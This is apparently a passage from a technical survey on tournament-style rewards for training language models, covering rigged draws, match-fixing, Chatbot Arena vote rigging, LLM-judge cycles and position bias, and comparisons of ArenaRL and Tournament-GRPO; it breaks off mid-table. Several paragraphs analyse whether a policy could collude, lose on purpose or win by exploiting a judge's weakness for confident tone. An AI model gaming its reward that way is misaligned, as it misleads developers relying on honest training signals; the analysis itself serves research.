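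For arbitrary prizes between 0 and 1, the quicksort rule limits any pair's gain to 1/3, the same bound as for a single prize. If every prize is within ε of the evenly spaced ones, k competitors can gain at most 2kε. In *Extending Randomized Single Elimination Bracket to Multiple Prize Vectors*, Graf, McDowell and Vera extended the random knockout in two ways to rank the whole field, but both versions are still vulnerable to match-fixing under evenly spaced prizes. If A would beat B in the first round and then lose to C, whom B would beat, A can lose to B on purpose so that the pair gets two wins instead of one.

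### Choosing the draw

An organiser who knows who would beat whom can try to find a draw in which the entrant they prefer wins. Vu, Altman and Shoham first posed this problem in 2009, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* (2026). The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a field of eight has only 315 different knockout draws, and a program can try them all.

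The organiser often doesn't need to search for a favourable draw. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) builds on a result about players called kings. A player is a king if, for every player it loses to, it beats someone who beats that player. Any king that beats at least n/2 players in a field of n can win under some draw, so four wins are enough for a king in a field of eight.

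Seeding limits the organiser's power to choose the winner. Suppose X beats everyone except Z, and only Y can beat Z. Without seeds, the organiser can make X win by having Y eliminate Z early. If Y and Z are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final, so Z will reach the final and X cannot win. But Manurangsi and Suksompong also show that such cases are exceptional. If results are random and every player has at least a modest chance of beating every other, the organiser of a large tournament can very probably make any player win, with or without seeds. The chance required shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, where n is the number of players.

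Such manipulation depends on cycles or upsets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* points out that a favourite who belongs to no cycle can win only if nobody beats it. So with eight responses and a judge whose preferences are perfectly consistent, A wins under every draw.

The organiser can, however, use the draw to change who takes the lower places. The organiser can have A knock out B in the first round, as in the earlier example, and can also put A to D in one half and E to H in the other. E, the fifth-best response, then reaches the final and earns the runner-up's reward. Choosing the draw is therefore a more serious problem for training than the theorems about the winner suggest.

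### Cases from sport, chess and leaderboards

At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton doubles pairs for trying to lose. The tournament began with groups of four, and two pairs from each advanced to a knockout seeded by group results. After an upset, one of the world's best pairs had a low seed. Several other pairs preferred a lower place in their own group because it would keep them away from that pair for longer. In the account by Schneider and colleagues, the eight players were trying to improve their chances of a medal, and playing well would have hurt those chances under this format. They cite a 2014 analysis by Pauly, which found that the group stage causes the problem and that no redesign of the knockout would remove it.

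The 1982 football World Cup, which also began with groups, provides the standard example of two teams apparently cooperating. West Germany and Austria played the last match of their group knowing that a narrow West German win would advance both teams and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored early, both sides more or less stopped trying, and the match ended 1–0. No formal investigation followed. Organisers now schedule the last two matches of each group at the same time, so teams have less information to act on.

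Players in Swiss tournaments are sometimes suspected of deliberately losing or drawing an early game to meet weaker opponents and finish higher. Chess players call this the Swiss gambit. When the former world champion Viswanathan Anand recovered strongly from a first-round loss at the 2019 Grand Swiss, commentators joked or suspected that he had played it. To measure whether the gambit helps, Cseh, Führlich and Lenzner (2023, *The Swiss Gambit*) simulated 1,000 tournaments with 32 players and five rounds, using pairing software that the international chess federation endorses. For each game in the first three rounds, they worked out whether a player would finish higher by giving up a win or a draw.

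When the player could predict every later result, there were about 12 such opportunities per tournament, each worth a little over two places. With 11 rounds there were 54, each worth about three places. They then drew results at random, with probabilities based on almost four million real games, and had the player estimate the value of a loss from 200 simulations of the remaining rounds. Almost no opportunities remained, and those the method identified improved the player's placing by about zero on average. Even this player had an unrealistic advantage, since it could wait for every other game in the round to finish before deciding.

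The effect on the ranking was small on average, but it can be larger when there are few players. In an example with eight players and three rounds, the fourth-best player gains one place by losing its first game on purpose, and the number of pairs of players ranked in the wrong order rises from one to four.

Rating systems allow a slower kind of manipulation, in which arranged games move points from many players to one. Under the Elo formula with K = 32, a player rated 1500 would reach 2000 after a little over a hundred arranged wins against a series of opponents rated 1500. The best-known suspected case is that of Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia whose American rating passed 2700 in the 1990s through games against fellow inmates. Critics accused him of arranging results, while others blamed the closed pool of players, in which newcomers brought in rating points that could not leave.

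Public leaderboards for language models use similar ratings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry strengths. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attempts to push one model up the table, but did not attack the live site. The obvious strategy is to identify the models behind the answers and vote only when the favoured one appears, which happens in just 2/K of matches with K models and random pairings. Strategies that cast a vote in every match worked better. A vote on two other models can also change the favourite's position, because a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results together.

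A developer can also gain without casting any votes by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true level.

### What carries over to responses from one policy

No experiment appears to have tested whether a policy can learn to lose comparisons on purpose or collude in a training tournament. The arguments below are based on the rules of the formats and of GRPO.

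Losing on purpose seems the manipulation least likely to carry over to language model training. The policy usually finishes its responses before the pairings are made, so a response bad enough to lose to a weak opponent will be just as bad against the next one. The policy also has no forecast of later results, and without one the Swiss gambit rarely helped even chess players.

Match-fixing has no obvious benefit either. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so no arrangement can make all eight responses better off. A pair could gain jointly in several formats, but if one response gave up reward to help the other, GRPO would give it a lower advantage and make that kind of response less likely. In the terms of the theory, each response is completely selfish, and fair and safe rules exist for that case.

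All the responses come from the same parameters, which complicates this a little. If three responses open with a summary and five don't, the update to that habit depends roughly on the total advantage of the three. Responses that share a habit therefore form a kind of coalition, though they don't coordinate. With round-robin win rates, the result of Dale and colleagues is reassuring, because matches within the coalition cancel out. The habit earns a positive total only if the responses that have it beat the others more than half the time. In a knockout, the total also depends on which response wins when two members of the coalition meet, but the judge decides that match and the policy has no evident way to arrange the result.

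#### The draw and the anchor

The program that makes the draw does not rig it for any response, and a random draw helps none of them on average. A draw based on an anchor is not random, though. Zhang and colleagues seed a knockout by each response's results against the anchor, and *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same seeding as the first step of its own method. This has the same structure as the Olympic badminton tournament, where a better result in the first stage can lead to a worse draw in the second.

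If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the choice of anchor could decide which style of response wins. Consider an invented group of three "rock" responses, three "paper" and two "scissors", where paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. If the anchor is a rock, the three papers beat it and become the top seeds, while the two scissors lose to it and become the bottom seeds. The scissors beat the top two papers in the first round, but later lose to rocks, one in a semi-final and the other in the final, so a rock wins the tournament. Similarly, a paper wins if the anchor is a paper, and a scissors wins if the anchor is a scissors.

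The policy generates the anchor without random sampling, so the anchor will often resemble the policy's usual style. If cycles are common, seeding the tournament from the anchor could entrench that style, whereas a random draw would favour whatever beats it. A simple check is to repeat some tournaments with a different anchor and count how many winners change.

A response might also affect which opponents it faces when a system judges responses as they finish. *Reasoning Arena* compares each new response with three that have already finished, so a long response is more likely to meet short ones. If short responses were weaker, raw win rates would favor long responses because they face easier opponents. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths, as *Reasoning Arena* does, should remove most of this advantage.

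#### Near-duplicate responses

A policy often gives nearly the same answer several times. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that this may be quite common among chatbot responses, and that the Borda count, a voting rule closely related to the average win rate, is badly affected by it. No cycle is needed. Suppose the judge prefers X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time, and chooses at random between two copies of the same answer. These are the expected win rates in two groups of eight:

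| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X, six Y, one Z | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| One X, one Y, six Z | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

X is ahead in the first group and Y in the second, although the judge's preferences are the same in both.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large strengths has this weakness too. They also demonstrate it by training reward models on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance received the highest average reward at first, but art did after they added near-copies of some descriptions. Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other, so near-copies share roughly the weight of a single answer. With these weights,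 the rewards for the three topics hardly changed. The experiment used a single prompt and was designed to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often duplicates matter.

In the example above, counting each distinct answer once gives X 0.60, Y 0.65 and Z 0.25 in both groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes a rule that ranks each response by how many others it would beat in a majority of comparisons. That rule puts X first in both groups, but establishing a majority requires comparing each pair repeatedly, and the size of the majority doesn't affect the ranking.

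It is unclear whether a training reward should correct for duplicates. If the aim is for the new policy to beat the old one, and the old one writes Z three-quarters of the time, then Y is the better response to encourage. The correction makes more sense if the aim is a stable measure of quality. In either case, six copies of Z raise Y's reward while Z stays below average, so duplicates distort the ranking but don't reward the policy for repeating itself.

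#### Appeals to the judge

A response can still gain reward without being better by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, for instance with a confident tone, and policies can learn to do this. The theorems don't rule this out, because they take the result of each honest match as given. The size of the gain depends on the format. Knockout rewards are concentrated at the top, so raising a response from the 90th percentile to the very top gains nearly three times as much in a randomly drawn knockout of eight as in a round-robin.

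## How reliable language models are as referees

In a training tournament, a language model decides each match, so its errors affect the results in every format. Two kinds of error can be detected without knowing which response is better. The model can produce preference cycles, where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it can change its verdict when the same two responses are shown in the opposite order.

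### Preference cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They chose four sets of three models and had a judge compare the three models' answers to each instruction in pairs, twice in each order. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now several generations old.

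| Quality of the three models | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. On more than 96% of instructions, the order in which the answers were presented affected at least one of its verdicts.

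Later measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. But Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found practically none with six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, that ranked school texts and student essays. One probable reason is that they had each judge read every pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, so an unstable verdict could not complete a cycle. Inconsistencies appeared instead in 4% to 29% of triples, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This pattern can be legitimate if two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

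Cycles also tend to disappear when results are pooled over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models after averaging over all instructions, and *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for writing jokes, found none with either of two judges. Training does not average this way, because each tournament covers a single prompt.

A judge can be wrong without producing cycles. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce one. Whether a single error creates a cycle depends on which match it affects. If the judge reverses only the result between two neighbours in the true order, no cycle appears, but reversing only a match between responses four places apart creates three cycles of three responses each.

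### Responses from one policy are harder to judge

Eight responses from one policy are usually closer in quality than answers from eight different models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much this matters, using 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, as a policy would in reinforcement learning. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs in both orders. These are the shares of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted, for some of the judges:

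| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The language models' inconsistency roughly tripled. The human figures measure something slightly different, because a different person judged each order, but they show that the task is hard for people too.

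Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average was 4.1. At least 3.75 of those changes were needed to resolve pairs whose verdicts conflicted when the order was swapped, one change per pair. Cycles among its stable verdicts must therefore have been rare, and sensitivity to order was a much bigger problem.

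Judges are also less accurate on close pairs. Chen, Wan and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on counselling sessions with those of two professional counsellors, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was at least 0.96 for matches between a strong model and a weak one, but only about 0.57 for matches between two strong models. The counsellors still agreed with each other on those closer matches, with a kappa of 0.85, so the judge missed some real differences.

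Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs matters less than it seems, because swapping two nearly equal items barely damages a ranking. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for 22% of pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4 nano did so for 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the human one, at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the most unequal pairs, but not on the closest ones, predicted ranking accuracy well.

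This argument applies only partly to training. Brocai and Becker's datasets each contained 200 texts of widely varying quality, so the easy pairs could determine most of the ranking. A group of eight similar responses may have few easy pairs, and GRPO turns whatever ranking results into full-size advantages. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more when competitors are closely matched.

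### Position bias in current judges

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often newer judges change their verdict when the order of the responses changes. It used MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that each have one correct answer.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
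| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The best judges are now much more consistent than those of 2023, but these rates probably understate the problem in training. Each JudgeBench pair contains a definite mistake for a strong judge to find, whereas two travel plans from the same policy may differ only slightly. Developers may also prefer a smaller judge to save money, and the smaller judges in the table do considerably worse.

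Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the table, with a test–retest score of 0.99 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but it was also the most sensitive to order. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which ran identical comparisons ten times, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of prompts, yet it has a strong position bias. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare news summaries in both orders, it chose the summary shown second both times in 794 cases, and the summary shown first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little preference for either position, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use.

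### Remedies for position bias

The most thorough remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this in training and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie, so the bias produces ties instead of false wins.

Presenting each pair of responses in a random order takes one call instead of the two needed to judge both orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a random order when collecting rewards. Position bias then favors no response on average, but it still adds noise to each verdict. Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased cycles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences were often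 near 50%, where tiny differences decide the result.

When every response is compared with the same anchor, a third option that also takes one call is to use the same order for all responses to a prompt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the policy's responses always came first for some prompts and always second for others. According to the report, the bias cancels out within each group because all responses in the group have the same advantage or handicap.

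This is exactly true only if the bias adds a constant to every reward. Suppose it adds 2 to a response's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Without the bias, a response half a unit stronger than the anchor would beat it 62% of the time, and one half a unit weaker would beat it 38% of the time, a gap of 24 points. With the bias, they would win 92% and 82% of the time, a gap of 11 points. A strong bias therefore weakens the signal even though it favours no response over another, much as a badly chosen anchor does.

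Interleaving sections of two long texts can reduce a judge's bias toward the text it reads first. When Chen, Wan and colleagues presented whole counselling sessions one after the other, their judge chose the first 56.8% of the time and the second 37.5%. Judging both orders spreads this bias evenly between the competitors without reducing it, so they cut the sessions into stages and interleaved them, with A's first stage followed by B's first, B's second and A's second. The split became 47.4% to 46.0%. The method needs texts with matching stages, so it might suit research reports with a fixed outline better than free-form stories.

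*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) aims to avoid most of the second calls by training a simple linear classifier to predict whether swapping the order would change the judge's verdict. The classifier uses the judge's internal activations from just before the first verdict. Developers could then repeat only the pairs it flags, if they have access to those activations.

Better instructions help a little. Feng and colleagues had judges write down criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced conflicts between the two orders by 16%. Combining three strong judges reduced conflicts by only 2% on the hard version, compared with the best of the three alone. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

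### How much the anchor matters

AlpacaEval's baseline model has the same role as the anchor in a tournament. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. The rankings differed even though the pooled results contained no cycles, because small inconsistencies are enough to change them. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

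A round-robin with Bradley–Terry strengths needs no baseline. After a correction for answer length, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval. Without the correction, the figures were 85.4% and 81.4%. Xu and colleagues also tried a schedule inspired by the Swiss system and binary search, which adds a model to a leaderboard by comparing it with opponents near its estimated strength. A model needs about five opponents instead of 19 to join a leaderboard of 20, and the rankings agreed with human rankings nearly as well.

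These results support using several opponents, but each match in that study covered the whole set of instructions. Comparing a response with five opponents on a single prompt gives much weaker evidence. *RRC* (2026) applies the idea to training by comparing each response with a few anchors, optionally with several votes per comparison, and counting its wins. The anchors come from outside the current policy's samples, so their quality doesn't change as the policy does.

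### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge on 500 pairs of programs, in which one program had passed a set of hidden tests and the other had failed. When the judge saw both programs together, it picked the right one 86.2% of the time. When it judged each program alone as correct or incorrect, it got both right in only 59.2% of pairs, mainly because it accepted 38% of the failing programs.

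These two figures exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would score 50% when comparing two programs and 25% when judging each one separately. In about 40% of pairs, the judge gave both programs the same verdict, usually that both were correct. If these ties are broken at random, the separate verdicts pick the right program about 79% of the time. Comparing the programs directly is then better by about seven points, which is still useful. Using graded scores instead of correct-or-incorrect verdicts might narrow the gap further.

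By contrast, Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant features sway comparisons more easily than scores. They tested four open models from 2024 as judges, using another model to rewrite the response a judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more confident, elaborate or flattering with the same content. Scores may have been steadier partly because they are coarse, since responses designed to be equally good received identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. But when a confident response broke some of its formatting instructions, scores still reliably ranked it below one that followed them, while comparisons became much less accurate.

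The two findings are compatible if reading responses side by side makes every difference more noticeable, whether a bug or a tone of voice. Comparisons should then work best when the important differences are large and the judge can recognise them. Both conditions are less certain for open-ended responses from one policy. On Feng and colleagues' hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and comparisons agreed on only 33% of pairs, down from 69% on the easy version. Random choices among the three possible verdicts, including a tie, would agree about as often as on the hard version, but the figure doesn't show which method was right.

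Some methods, such as ArenaRL, combine the two by scoring both responses in the same call. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025, *Knockout LLM Assessment*) ran knockouts in which the judge scored both answers, and averaged each answer's scores over its matches. With three Llama models marking university exams and translations, the average correlation with expert marks rose from 0.405 for separate scoring to 0.475 when the judge saw each pair in both orders. For the largest model on translations, however, it fell from 0.397 to 0.268. A second response can give a weak judge a useful reference point, but can distract one that already scores well without it.

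### What the errors do to each format

The damage from an isolated error depends on how many other matches can outweigh it. These figures use the earlier eight-response examples, with rewards based on wins:

| Format | Matches per response | Change in advantage from one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 7 | about 0.4 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 3 | about 1.2 |
| Anchor near the middle | 1 | about 2.2 |
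| Knockout | 1 to 3 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

Suppose a quarter of verdicts depend on order, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, and the order is random. If all other verdicts are right, one verdict in eight is wrong. A response that deserves to win its first knockout match then has a 12.5% chance of being eliminated. In a Swiss tournament, it has a 33% chance of at least one wrong result in three rounds, but an early loss brings easier opponents, so it can partly recover. In a round-robin, the random orders typically shift its total by about two-thirds of a win.

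The organiser can also balance how often each response comes first, as Swiss chess tournaments balance colours because White has an advantage. In a round-robin of eight, each response can come first in three or four of its seven matches. In three Swiss rounds, each can come first once or twice. Half the responses in a knockout play only once, so balance is impossible unless the referee judges each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, one response must still advance in a knockout, whereas the other formats allow a tie.

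When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the outcome of a knockout or a short Swiss tournament depends on the draw, but the outcome of a round-robin does not, as in the earlier example. An anchor format cannot reveal cycles, because the judge compares each response only with the anchor.

Correcting a bias directly can help more than changing the tournament format, because a bias that affects every match remains however the responses are paired. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, correcting for length raised the correlation with human rankings by 11 to 14 points, while replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin raised it by 1 to 4.

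## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

A format that ranks responses more accurately should produce better training rewards, but only a training run shows whether the policy improves. Each run takes a lot of compute, so most papers train one policy per reward method and have a language model grade its responses on a benchmark.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues), one of the first two methods, both from 2025, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on creative writing. It used an anchor format, picking one response at random from each prompt's group as the anchor and comparing the others with it. A response got an advantage of +1 if it beat the anchor and −1 if it did not. The paper reports steady improvement and less reward hacking (raising the reward without getting better) than with an ordinary reward model.

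*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a full round-robin to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. With pointwise rewards, scores kept rising while the images turned oversaturated or unnaturally dark. Rewarding each image by its win rate within a group of eight images avoided this. On the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the round-robin model scored 69.46, compared with 63.62 for the best pointwise reward and 61.30 before training. On T2I-CompBench, an older benchmark, the lead was only 51.85 to 50.20. The round-robin and pointwise runs also used different judges, which may explain some of the gain.

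### Five formats for travel planning

ArenaRL, from January 2026, has the broadest comparison of formats. Zhang and colleagues first used 2,600 worked examples to teach Qwen3-8B-Base to use map, flight and train tools. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy per format, with groups of eight responses judged by the larger Qwen3-Max. The test had 250 travel requests, 50 for each of five tasks. Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each plan with one from a strong commercial model.

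The table shows the trained policies' win rates in percent. It lists the task of finding places near a given point separately from the other four tasks, which cover routes, transport options, day trips, and longer trips.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Nearby search | Average of the other four | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 29.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Anchor | 7 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
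| Swiss | 12 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 69.9 | 23.2 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout nearly matches the round-robin with half the comparisons. The overall averages support this, but the differences between formats come almost entirely from one task, nearby search. On the other four tasks, all five formats score within 1.5 points of each other, and the seeded knockout scores lowest.

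The test is also small. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about four. The 0.4-point difference between the seeded knockout and the round-robin is therefore negligible, and the 4.2-point difference between the seeded knockout and the Swiss system could easily be due to chance. The 27-point gap between those two formats on nearby search is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. But the paper gives only one result per format, and a second training run might come out differently.

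Zhang and colleagues also say the seeded knockout's rewards are nearly as accurate as the round-robin's. Their evidence is the trained policy's win rate, which depends on many things besides ranking accuracy.

ArenaRL's headline result on the same benchmark, 41.8%, comes from the same seeded knockout with groups of 16 instead of eight. With the larger groups, the score on nearby search fell slightly, from 69.9% to 66.1%, but the average on the other four tasks, where the choice of format had made almost no difference, rose from 23.2% to 35.7%.

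A seeded knockout among 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin among eight. With nearly the same amount of judging, the knockout reached 41.8% and the round-robin 32.9%. This is a better argument for formats that need few comparisons than the results at equal group size. However, the policy has to generate twice as many responses, which takes a lot of compute for agents that make many tool calls.

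#### The pointwise baselines

In the main experiment, pointwise scoring produced little or no improvement. GRPO finished at 16.4%, where it started, and GSPO, a variant that limits each update per response instead of per token, reached 17.2%. Even ArenaRL with groups of two reached 20.8%. However, the pointwise judge saw only the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. The test judges graded those steps too, so the gap combines the effect of comparing responses with the effect of giving the judge more information.

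The results on web research are more extreme. Many responses ran out of space before they reached an answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model finished 32 of 100 test reports. After pointwise GRPO it finished 17, and after ArenaRL 99. Among finished reports, GRPO won 25.2% of comparisons and ArenaRL 64.3%, but the GRPO figure is based on only 17 reports. Bunched scores don't explain the drop from 32 to 17 well, because a score should easily distinguish a finished report from a missing one, so something else probably went wrong in the pointwise runs.

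The gap was smaller but still clear on three writing benchmarks, where each response is a single text and nearly always complete. ArenaRL scored 80.30, compared with 73.60 for GRPO and 72.17 for the model before reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-Max graded responses in both training and half of the test, so the test could favour policies that had learned what it scores highly. Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic grades with human ones and found 73.9% agreement. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to come from fitting Qwen3-Max's grading, but part of it could.

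### Repeated knockouts for research reports

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested Tournament-GRPO on longer texts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with eight responses sampled per prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses using five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each prompt. The same judge also graded the trained model's reports on the test benchmark, Deep Research Bench.

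They ran ten versions of the tournament, with comparisons in pairs or in groups of four and with one to eight repeats. These are the overall scores after the first epoch (600 steps) and the second (1,100 steps):

| Repeats | Pairs, first epoch | Pairs, second epoch | Groups of four, first epoch | Groups of four, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
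| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The untrained model scored 32.13. Training with a round-robin raised this to 46.25 after the first epoch and 50.57 after the second. Five pointwise methods scored between 35.95 and 42.79 after the first epoch. After the second, one of them, GDPO, reached 50.71, slightly more than the round-robin. GDPO standardises the scores on each criterion separately before adding them up, which stops a criterion with widely spread scores from dominating the total.

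The paper's main claim is a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. This figure compares the best of ten tournament settings with the only round-robin run, but GDPO was a slightly stronger baseline than the round-robin. The ten settings average 47.15 after the first epoch and 51.81 after the second, so the typical lead over the round-robin is about one point. Six of the ten settings beat the round-robin after the second epoch.

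The scores also vary erratically as repeats increase. Three repeats in pairs gave the best score of all after the first epoch and the second-worst after the second, while four repeats in pairs went from below average to almost the top. More repeats should reduce the effect of chance in the draw, so results should improve or level off. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training, but ordinary variation between runs explains the pattern at least as well, since the experiment ran each setting only once. If ten runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of three points, the best would on average be 4.6 points above the mean, about the size of the claimed lead.

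The order looks more sensible after a third epoch, when the scores with pairs rose with the number of repeats, from 51.91 with one repeat to 54.46 with four and 55.34 with eight. The paper gives no round-robin result after the third epoch.

#### Other judges and another benchmark

A second judge provides better evidence for the tournaments. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had played no part in training, regrade the policies from the first epoch. The round-robin policy scored 35.50, and the four tournament policies scored between 38.64 and 43.06. The setting with three repeats, which had lost to the round-robin under the original judge, beat it by about three points. The best of the pointwise methods under the original judge came last among the trained policies. Tournament training therefore did more than fit the policy to one judge's preferences, but the ranking of methods clearly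 depends on the judge.

Repeating this grading three times changed the scores by about 0.1 points or less, so the grading is repeatable. These repeats don't measure how much the results would differ with a new training run.

The tournaments' lead over the round-robin disappeared on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. The round-robin scored 51.69, and the tournaments with one to four repeats scored 51.30, 52.54, 51.56 and 51.05. All five beat the best pointwise method, which scored 50.55.

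One further experiment used a smaller policy model, and another used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training judge. By the end of the second epoch, every tournament setting beat the better of the two versions of GRPO with pointwise scores by 1.6 to 8.1 points. These runs strengthen the case for tournaments over pointwise scores, but they did not include a round-robin or GDPO.

#### Why seven calls took five times as long as eight

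The running times are puzzling. Yang and colleagues report these averages for the first epoch, with tournaments in pairs:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 11.48 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.65 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.91 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.77 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.05 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.59 |

A single knockout makes fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took more than five times as long. The calls cannot be the main reason, because each additional knockout adds seven calls but only three to five hours. Extending that trend back to zero knockouts leaves about 55 hours that the number of comparisons doesn't explain. The gap is even harder to explain because the pointwise figure averages five methods, some of which make a separate call for every criterion, or at least 40 calls per prompt.

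Comparisons take longer because the judge has to read two reports instead of one, and a knockout also has to wait for all eight responses and then for each round to finish. But the round-robin, which never waits between rounds, took longer than four knockouts with the same number of calls. A larger cause could be that comparisons teach the policy to search more and write longer reports, which would slow every step, including generation. The judge may also have run on a different setup in the pointwise experiments. The paper does not break down the hours, so these explanations are guesses.

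Other teams' training times suggest the large gap is avoidable. In *RRC*, training took 8.2 hours with an ordinary reward model and 13.2 hours with a round-robin. That team ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped judging with policy updates. Its judge had only eight billion parameters, and its policy used no tools.

### A rerun on shorter answers

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reran several methods, training on 2,560 general prompts with groups of eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged responses during training and graded all four benchmarks. The table shows average scores for two policies.

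| Reward | What the judge does | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
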